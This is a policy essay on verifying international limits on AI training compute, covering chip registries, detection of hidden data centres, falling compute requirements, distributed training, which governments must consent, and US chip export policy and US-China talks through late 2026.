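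Some sites would still be impossible to verify, and the draft would require their owners to switch off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count on this as a last resort, because inspectors can easily tell whether a building full of chips has power. A government could therefore enforce a strict cap today if it were willing to shut down a large part of its AI industry. Better technology would mostly lower the economic cost of enforcement, which may decide whether anyone agrees to a cap.

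### What suppliers can build in and what hosts must allow

The small number of chip suppliers makes it much easier to get verification equipment into use. If Nvidia added a secure counter or a licence check to its next chip, every country that bought the chip would get the feature. Buyers' governments would not have to design anything, and a government that wanted chips without the feature would have few other suppliers to buy from.

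But most of the checks take place where the chips are. Someone has to install the taps and meters, inspect the cables, and take the developer's records to a trusted computer. The host government has to let these people in and may have to pass a law that makes private companies cooperate, neither of which a chipmaker can do for it.

The draft treaty shows how much a host might have to accept. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to give the treaty's technical body access to all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would then both have to approve the run in writing, at the site. At MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^22 would cost only about $10,000, so a university in Brazil or South Korea would need permission from two foreign governments for a fairly ordinary research project. If licensing began at 10^25 FLOP instead,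 only runs costing around $10 million or more would need permission, and far fewer developers would be inspected.

Signed reports and licences are the main exception, because both can work from a distance. A supplier state could sell only chips that report regularly and stop working if their reports cease. A buyer that refused to allow the reports would lose the use of chips it had already paid for, as well as future deliveries. This is the strongest control suppliers could have, and it would remove much of the need for inspectors to enter the country. It also relies most on unproven technology, since the chips would have to resist tampering by a government that could study them in its own laboratories for years.

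A government can also avoid inspections at home by renting chips abroad instead of having a large data centre in its own country, provided that the host country admits inspectors and the national program hands over its records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that monitoring becomes easier when computing is concentrated in fewer countries, because fewer governments have to take part. If thirty programs shared data centres in five countries, only those five governments would have to admit inspectors.

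## Existing chips and falling computing needs

Counting chips as they leave the factory misses every chip sold before the count began. The count also protects an agreement only while a forbidden training run needs more chips than someone could hide, and every year developers need fewer chips to get the same result. Koopmanschap and Barten asked which part of an agreement would fail first as the number of chips needed falls.

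They divide enforcement into three tasks for inspectors: keeping monitored data centres from doing forbidden work, making sure that all new chips go to monitored data centres, and finding undeclared older chips. For each task they look for a breaking point, the amount of computing below which the available methods stop working.

Koopmanschap and Barten see no clear point at which lowering the cap would make inspections fail at monitored data centres, because inspectors watch every chip and can have the power cut if they are in doubt. A lower cap brings more owners under inspection and costs more, but the method stays the same. Tracking new chips is similar, since an inspector who follows each chip from the factory to a declared building doesn't need to know how many chips a forbidden run would take. Secret factories would become a bigger worry under a low cap, because a smaller and cruder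 factory might then be good enough. But they point out that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centre it supplied, so they expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first.

This seems right about the method of tracking but seems to understate how accurate tracking must be. Nvidia should ship 23 million H100e in 2026. Inspectors could lose track of at most about one in 2,300 of these if a forbidden run takes 10,000 H100e, and one in 500,000 if it takes 46. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as the number needed falls, though they see no particular number at which tracking stops working.

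### The chips already sold

If tracking works, no new chips can join the hidden ones, so inspectors need to search only for chips sold before the agreement began. Members would declare most of these when they joined. To estimate how many could be left, Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to specific companies and attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

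The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The estimate is also uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "other" group, which had inflated the total by about 1 million H100e. That error is as large as the whole amount that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing.

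Even a correct list of owners would not tell inspectors where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the data centres that house 15% of the total. That figure, based on the 13 large American sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a share of 44% across 86 sites by September 2026. A small research group using public sources therefore nearly tripled its coverage in ten months, while the total was growing quickly. Governments with spies, tax records and customs data could presumably do much better.

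The rest will be harder to find, because Epoch AI started with the largest sites. It told 404 Media that many data centres below 100 megawatts get less attention and could add up to a significant amount of AI computing.

### Which sites a satellite can find

Analysts recognize an AI data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation are also signs, though Epoch AI notes that substations in China are often indoors. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signs differ at smaller sites. The last two columns of the table below add the time each site would take to reach the lowest and highest proposed caps, at the speed assumed in earlier examples.

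| Size (H100e) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 790 years |

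A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents stands out because its cooling is unusually large for a building of its size. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100 equivalents looks like many other medium-sized buildings, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

Electricity records follow the same pattern. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run continuously at 10 megawatts, and a steady 100 kilowatts would go unnoticed among the millions of commercial customers in the United States.

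Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of about 10,000 H100e are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. They acknowledge that this limit rests on one analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer to look for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. With so few small sites in the sample, the true limit could be nearer 3 megawatts than 10. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the published ones.

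The limit is based on power, so more computing will fit under it as chips become more efficient. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100e and draws 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. At that rate, 10 megawatts would already run about 12,000 H100e.

A government trying to hide a site could do considerably better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state could run such a site off the grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data centre. Seismic sensors could detect vibration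 from the cooling fans of an underground site, but only if investigators already suspected the site and could get close to it. Informants are probably more useful than any of these instruments for finding hidden sites, because people have to supply and maintain the equipment.

These limits matter much more under a strict cap than a loose one. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take eight years on 10,000 H100s, so any site capable of seriously violating a cap at that level would be far larger than the smallest site satellite images can reveal. A site with 1,000 H100s would look like a hotel in those images but could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month.

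### How fast the need is falling

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. The most cited estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that this amount fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six for the yearly factor.

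Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and fitted both to the scores:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Putting models from different years on one scale let the researchers compare how much computing it took to reach the same capability. They estimated that this amount fell about sixfold a year using one method, and by a median of about tenfold a year using another, with a range of 2 to 400.

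MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It uses models from 2023 to 2025, counts training after pre-training, and fits a line through the models that reached each level with the least computing. This measures catch-up progress, or how much less computing a later developer needs to match a model someone else has already built. That rate is more relevant to a hidden program, which could do a lot of damage without leading the field.

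MIRI's range is probably too high, because later developers tune their models more closely to the tests and test questions leak into training data. Many later models also reason at length before answering, which saves computing in training but uses more every time the model runs. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the 2025 paper with Ho, still agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. In the same discussion, the person who made MIRI's estimate described the results more loosely as pointing to about 10 to 30 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the computing needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

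The choice of rate makes an enormous difference within a few years. Suppose a model takes 10,000 H100s for a month today, which is about 10^25 FLOP:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | H100s after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 | 5.9 |
| 6 times | 1,700 | 280 | 46 | 3.6 |
| 16 times | 630 | 39 | 2 or 3 | 2.3 |
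| 60 times | 170 | 3 | 1, for a day and a half | 1.6 |

These figures assume the run takes a month. A developer that took a year would need a twelfth as many chips, or about 31 H100s after three years of threefold annual progress. Within the first year, even at the slowest rate in the table, the site would become too small for satellites to detect reliably.

The table assumes that progress continues at its recent pace and applies equally to small runs, and there are good reasons to doubt both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains are much larger for big training runs. An earlier estimate put ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, but for a run of 10^16 FLOP the gain could be only about 20-fold, less than hardware gained over the same period. Such a run is a hundred million times smaller than the draft treaty's cap, so this is only weak evidence about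 runs large enough to matter. The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computing) to a single change, the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer design behind today's language models. If progress comes mostly in rare jumps, a yearly average does not reliably predict progress over the next three years.

An agreement might also slow the progress itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. If so, a ban on large training runs would make such advances rarer. But Epoch AI also suspects that most recent progress came from better training data, and a hidden program could copy good data without repeating the work that produced it.

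### Training across distant sites

A hidden program can spread its chips across several buildings. *Agora* (2026) lists what conventional large-scale training relies on: very fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and one operator whose hardware seldom fails. Researchers have been finding ways to train models without these.

Many of the new methods follow DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends out only the overall change in its weights. A second procedure combines the changes from all sites. A site can send even less by transmitting only the largest changes and saving the rest for later, or by exchanging with a few other sites instead of all of them. *SPICE* (2026) combines these savings and reports training better models than the decentralized methods it was compared with, while sending less data.

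The savings are large enough to make ordinary connections usable. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) puts the links available for decentralized training at under 10 gigabits per second. At 10 gigabits per second, the 200-gigabyte exchange in the earlier example of a 100-billion-weight model would take 160 seconds. If the sites exchanged only every 38 minutes, as INTELLECT-1 did, the exchanges would take up about 7% of the time.

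*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* also cites a method for training models of up to 100 billion weights this way, but other recent results are for much smaller models. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights, trained from scratch on scattered chips, matched conventionally trained models that used similar data and computing. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public training run in 2025 of a model with 7.5 billion weights, and argues that the field may be further ahead than many researchers realize. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tested DiLoCo in a small open-source training program, in both pre-training and later fine-tuning, and found what it calls critical limitations.

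The usual estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so training a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 1/2,000 of the computation used in the largest current runs, but four times the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. Training 100 billion weights on the same number of tokens would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, still less than a hundredth of the largest runs. Distributed training is therefore already a practical concern for the draft treaty, though it does not immediately threaten a cap near the frontier.

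The draft treaty would allow a group of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Together, 63 such groups would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if the distance between them did not slow them down, or in two months if it halved their speed. The chips would cost a little over $30 million at 2025 prices. The run would break the treaty, but an inspector who counted the chips in any one group would find no violation.

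Spreading chips across sites creates other evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten note that when chips are in one building, the traffic between them stays on internal cables that outsiders can't see. Between sites, some of the traffic has to cross outside networks. Sixty-three groups also need more landlords, technicians and electricity contracts than one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that investigators use financial records to look for suspicious chip rentals, and run stings to catch owners willing to rent to a secret project. It still predicts that AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical presence and research needs relatively few of them.

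### Worn-out chips and lower caps

Old chips wear out, typically after three to six years according to Epoch AI, although it says elsewhere that the exact figure is controversial. New sales also reduce the old chips' share of the total. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, then one year after a registry began, chips sold before it would make up 40% of all the computing power ever sold, and after two years they would make up 16%. This is a good reason to start a registry early, even without an agreement.

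But a falling share of the total doesn't help enforce a fixed cap, and the computing needed for training falls faster than chips wear out. Suppose someone hid 1,000 H100s and only 100 still worked six years later. If the computing needed fell threefold each year, it would have fallen 729-fold by then, so those 100 chips could train what would take almost 73,000 H100s today. The owner would still have to obtain the better methods, which is why the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as chips. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research, few enough for governments to interview.

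Governments could also lower the cap as training needs less computation. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^24 in about two years at threefold annual progress, or 15 months at sixfold. To keep that model out of reach, the cap would have to fall tenfold over the same period. With each tenfold reduction, inspectors would have to rule out hidden sites a tenth as large and check many more known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of these data centres contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

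Supporters of chip controls can still argue that the frontier is advancing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* finds that the record for computing at a single site doubles every seven months. A program cut off from new chips would therefore fall further behind the leaders, but it could still reach a fixed level of danger a few years late.

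### When a few hundred chips are enough

A program that already has enough chips can ignore the supplier. This weakens the supplier argument, which treats the number of programs as unimportant because every program has to keep buying chips. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of the world's AI computing power. Of a stock of 20 million H100e, that is 3.6 million, or 120,000 each if thirty countries shared it equally. A few countries and large companies hold most of it, but a country would need only 1,000 H100s to pass the draft treaty's cap in a month. Refusing to sell more chips would take years to stop such a country.

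Many of the chips that new national programs buy are also in the least transparent part of the market. According to Epoch AI, what Nvidia calls sovereign AI projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and private companies appear to own most of these projects. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these owners, so some of them are among those that inspectors would find hardest to trace.

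Smaller sites also make inspectors more dependent on the government of the country they are searching. Any country can examine satellite images of another, and these may be enough to find a site with 10,000 H100e. For a site with 1,000 H100e, inspectors would want aircraft or drones, which need permission to enter the airspace, and electricity records, which require help from local utilities. Each additional country with a few thousand undeclared chips would then require a separate search, which its government could obstruct.

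How soon this happens depends on the cap. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes 290,000 H100s. Few countries outside the United States and China could gather that many without new purchases, and nobody could easily hide them. A handful of suppliers could therefore probably enforce that cap against most programs for some years. If the computing needed to train a given model fell to a third each year, training the same model in 100 days would take about 11,000 H100s after three years, close to the smallest site that satellites reliably reveal. If it fell to a sixth each year, the run would take about 1,300.

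## Whose consent a chip-based agreement needs

How many governments have to agree depends on what the agreement regulates. The table below takes four rules that appear in some form in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. For each rule, it lists the governments without whose cooperation the rule would fail.

| Rule | Supplier states | Buyer states | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on chip production | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | None | Yes |
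| Register of chip locations | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | None for records of new chips, but every host country for inspections and older chips | Yes, for chips it makes or holds |
| Cap on use | Only as hosts of data centres, above all the United States | Every country with enough chips to break the cap | Yes |
| Ban on equipment sales | United States, Netherlands, Japan | None | Not if China is the target, but yes if it starts exporting machines |

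### Rules on making chips

The supplier argument works best for a limit on production. Taiwan has to agree because TSMC makes about 90% of advanced logic chips and packages virtually all high-end AI chips. South Korea and the United States have to agree because Samsung and Intel could otherwise take the orders TSMC turned away. The United States could do a lot alone by telling Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon to order fewer chips, but without access to the factories in Taiwan, nobody could confirm that total output had fallen.

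A chip-based agreement doesn't need buyers' consent, because a government can't increase the total number of chips by objecting to the limit. This holds whether there are three national AI programs or thirty.

China has to agree because Huawei will make about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) this year. That is small compared with Nvidia's output, but without China's agreement it would keep growing while everyone else's stood still, which the other supplier states would be unlikely to accept. China can also disrupt production elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026. Bernabei and colleagues point out that several other countries, from Kazakhstan to South Africa, mine metals that chipmakers need.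 A production limit doesn't require these countries' consent, because the worst they could do is reduce output further.

A ban on equipment sales needs the consent of the three countries whose companies make the machines essential to an advanced chip factory. It doesn't need the consent of buyers, including China if the ban is aimed at China. But China's consent would matter if the ban were meant to stop other countries from building chip factories, because China has begun to produce its own immersion lithography machines and could eventually export them.

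### Rules on holding and using chips

The three states that control chip production could also start a register of new chips. TSMC and the memory makers would report what they ship, and sellers could require each customer to report where its chips are. A buyer's government could forbid its companies from sending such reports abroad, but the suppliers could then stop selling to those companies.

This would produce a list of where owners say their newest chips are. Inspectors would have to enter buildings to check it, and the list would be incomplete until somebody declared the chips sold before it began. Both steps require the host government's help. China would have to supply records of its own chip production and of the chips it has imported, legally or not.

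A cap on use needs consent from the most countries, and the lower the cap, the more countries must agree. Breaking a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s. Countries other than the United States and China have roughly 3.6 million H100 equivalents in total, so at most 12 of them could have that many. Over a year, about 79,000 H100s would be enough, and up to 45 countries could have them. Breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes only 290 H100s, so almost any country could do it.

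Host governments also need some cooperation from their own companies. Bernabei and colleagues cite the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple help it get into a phone linked to the San Bernardino attack. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI found someone else to break into the phone before a court could settle whether the demand was legal. A government that wanted to put monitoring software on a developer's chips might face the same dispute. American developers may be more willing to cooperate than Apple was, since OpenAI's Sam Altman has told the Senate that the United States should lead an international agency to verify computing.

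An agreement among the governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and China could therefore limit both chip production and equipment sales. It would slow every AI program in the world, but it would not restrict what anyone did with the chips they already had. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains all four rules and a very low cap, so it needs nearly everyone's consent.

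### What the smaller suppliers would give up

A list of six is short, but four of the six would be paying for an agreement designed mainly around the other two.

**The Netherlands** would lose sales under either rule on making chips. A complete ban on equipment sales to China would cost ASML about a fifth of its revenue, and a worldwide limit on production would also reduce orders from TSMC and Samsung. The Dutch government would presumably want compensation, or at least a vote on how long the restrictions last. The MATCH Act offers neither and would override allies that didn't adopt similar controls.

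**Taiwan** has security at stake as well as money. The world's reliance on its chip factories gives the United States and others a reason to defend the island, so a rule that shrank the industry or moved production abroad could leave Taiwan less secure. Taiwan would also have to decide who may inspect the factories. The draft treaty gives China a leading role, but Taiwan's government would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials into TSMC's plants. Inspectors from third countries might be acceptable to both sides if Beijing trusted their count of the chips.

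**South Korea** is open to pressure from both China and the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants in China, which Beijing could obstruct and which need American permission to import advanced equipment. High-bandwidth memory has also become extremely profitable for both companies, and a production limit would cap their sales during a shortage.

**Japan** sells chipmaking tools through Tokyo Electron and other companies, so it would suffer losses as the Netherlands would. It has also spent heavily on the chipmaker Rapidus, and a production limit based on past output would leave almost no room for a new factory. Japan would probably demand a quota for Rapidus, and the other suppliers would have to give up some of theirs.

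The United States can make some of these decisions for its allies, but it needs their permission to inspect factories. A government it has just pressured has less reason to give that permission.

### American chip policy since January 2025

Every rule needs the consent of the United States, whose policy has changed direction several times in less than two years. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 capped most countries' purchases and, according to the Federal Register, put export controls on the weights of some of the most advanced AI models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply, but took another 18 months to rescind and replace it. Reuters reports that this gap allowed data centres to multiply in countries such as Singapore.

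The administration also began to relax its controls on China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Under a rule published the next month, officials were to judge each application on its merits instead of presuming, as before, that they should refuse it.

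The licensing records became public on 19 November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. These four companies, which account for 31% of the approved chips, are all on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military. Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, sponsors a bill to restrict such sales and had a motive to publish the figures, but they come from the Commerce Department's records.

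An H200 matches the H100's peak arithmetic speed and the MI325X exceeds it, so the approved chips would supply at least 879,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. A single government department could therefore have roughly doubled the supply of new chips available to China that year (leaving out smuggling and China's smaller chip designers) without asking any other supplier state.

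Very few of the chips seem to have arrived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by May. *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Licence conditions and Beijing's discouragement of American chips may each explain part of the gap.

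On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened policy again by releasing the rule on rented computing and on exports to five countries at risk of diversion. It put the rule into force three days later and allowed 60 days for comments afterwards. WilmerHale notes that the department's announcement described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

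In early 2025, a Singaporean data-centre company planning to buy Nvidia chips would have expected a cap on its country's purchases. By summer it could buy as many as it wanted, but in November 2026 it had three days' notice that it needed a licence. Singapore had done nothing to cause these changes.

### Three bills and a defence budget

Congress wants to put some of the restrictions into law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similarly powerful ones to China and other countries of concern. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips. Leaders in both chambers have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

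None of the three acts was law when Eastland reported on the bill on 4 December 2026. The House had passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but the two chambers still had to vote on a common text. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three acts needed, gave it on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the acts have a good chance of becoming law. But the White House often asks for changes at this stage, and a year earlier it helped Nvidia remove a similar measure that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

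The Overwatch Act has changed since the House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That version would have stopped Blackwell sales for at least two years and let Congress block a chip licence by joint resolution, much as it can block arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill because it would limit the president's discretion. Eastland says the ban in the revised version lasts at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent.

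The difference matters to anyone hoping for a steadier policy. An 18-month ban starting in December 2026 could end in June 2028, while Trump is still president. He told Fox News in November that the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once the chips were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

### Depending on one government's steadiness

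Chatham House observes that export controls work only while Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. An international agreement that relied on American controls would have the same weakness, and it would affect each group of countries differently.

Buyer states would have to believe they'd receive chips if they kept the rules. The Singaporean example suggests that good behaviour hasn't been enough so far. A government that can't predict its supply has a reason to stockpile, and stockpiles weaken any later threat to withhold chips.

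The other supplier states would have to believe that the United States would bear its share of the cost. In 2026 Congress was preparing to make the Netherlands stop selling fairly old chipmaking machines to China, while the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,000 American AI chips to China. Dutch officials could reasonably ask whether their restrictions served a common policy or protected Nvidia's market. Chatham House adds that each American reversal disrupts industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

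China would have to decide whether an American concession was worth what it had to give up in return. If a later administration might withdraw the concession, or a later Congress might forbid it, China would want something that can't be taken back, such as chips already delivered. It might also wait, in case the next reversal in US policy gave it the same thing without an agreement.

American policy has been steadier on the most advanced chips. Both administrations have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and disputes have mostly concerned older chips, rented computing power and sales to third countries. An agreement with narrow rules could build on that consistency. But even the recent tightening owed a lot to chance. It gained support in Congress after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed whom American officials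 believed to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. Democrats, who won both houses of Congress that month, have promised to investigate.

A permanent statutory ban would be harder to reverse than a regulation, which should reassure allies. It would also make a bargain with China harder. The draft treaty's presumption in favour of sales between members would imply offering Beijing advanced chips in return for inspections, and Congress would have to change the law before negotiators could do so. Legislators could avoid this by writing an exception into the ban for chips sold under a verified agreement.

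Supplier states could also make some decisions jointly instead of leaving them to the United States. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan each agreed not to change the conditions of sale without the consent of, say, three others, a buyer's terms would no longer depend on a single election. The United States would have to give up some of its freedom to act alone, and little in its recent behaviour suggests that it wants to.

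### Chinese distrust of American chips

China has its own reasons to doubt a system built into Nvidia's products. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for someone other than the owner to access or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the regulator published no technical evidence for it.

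Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D. Security may not have been their only motive, because any order Nvidia lost could go to Huawei. Chinese companies seem less worried than their government. In November 2026 the companies were hurrying to rent American chips in overseas data centres before the new rule arrived, according to reporting cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

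American conduct has since given the regulator better arguments. The Tech Portal says Washington reportedly hid trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers. A tracker in a shipment is very different from a secret circuit in a processor, but a Chinese official who learned of the tracker would struggle to rule out the circuit. Nvidia will also require some foreign cloud companies to use tracking software that supports US government audits.

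An international agreement would call for location reports, usage counters and expiring licences in every chip. Beijing accused Nvidia of hiding these same features in the H20. It might drop its objection if it had agreed to the features and could confirm that they did nothing else. Confirming that would be hard, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and no laboratory can check them all for an unwanted function.

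### Hardware that both sides could inspect

Putting the checks in a separate, much simpler device, such as a tap on a network cable, is more practical than modifying the AI chip. Both governments would have to settle several things, in order, before they could trust the device.

The two governments would first agree on a published design, including all the software, so that engineers on each side could confirm what the device measures and reports. A factory would then make more devices than the data centres needed. Each government would pick some at random and take them apart in its own laboratory, and the rest would go into use under seals from both sides. If someone had altered 1% of the devices, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The laboratory would still have to recognise the alteration, which is why the device should be simple. Each later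 software update would need both governments' signatures, so that neither could change the software alone.

An older manufacturing process would make this easier. Chinese factories can already make 28 nm chips, which are probably good enough for many monitoring tasks. Each side could therefore make its own device and let the other side inspect it, and both devices could monitor the same cable. The host would control the only line out of the building, so neither device could send a developer's secrets abroad.

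American export rules cover technical information as well as chips, so Nvidia would probably need a licence to give Chinese inspectors the details of how its processors communicate. China would have to open Huawei's systems to American inspectors in return, and Huawei might fear that the United States would use what it learned to tighten sanctions.

Separate devices would also reduce what suppliers can do on their own. Nvidia can build a feature into every chip it sells, but it can't make China trust that feature. Once both governments have to approve the equipment and let each other install it, the number of chip suppliers hardly matters.

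### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have started to talk about AI, but not yet about a chip-based agreement. In May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing the technology. In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced some useful new working groups but no major breakthroughs.

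Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

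None of the commitments reported from these meetings involves inspecting chips or data centres, counting chips or limiting training runs. The promise about military decisions would be especially hard to verify, because a chip runs the same way whether or not an officer approves what the model recommends. The incident channel and agreement on basic terms are more relevant to verification. The channel gives each government someone to call when it suspects a breach, and a compute cap would need an agreed definition of a frontier model. Before the talks began, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to look for definitions like this one, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

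The two governments are furthest apart on chips. China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention them, although Beijing had threatened countermeasures that week over the new American rule. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said after returning from Shenzhen that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The trade board the two countries set up in 2026 appears to cover only non-sensitive goods, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* concludes that semiconductors, AI and export controls remain outside it. A deal that traded chips for inspections would have no obvious place on either agenda.

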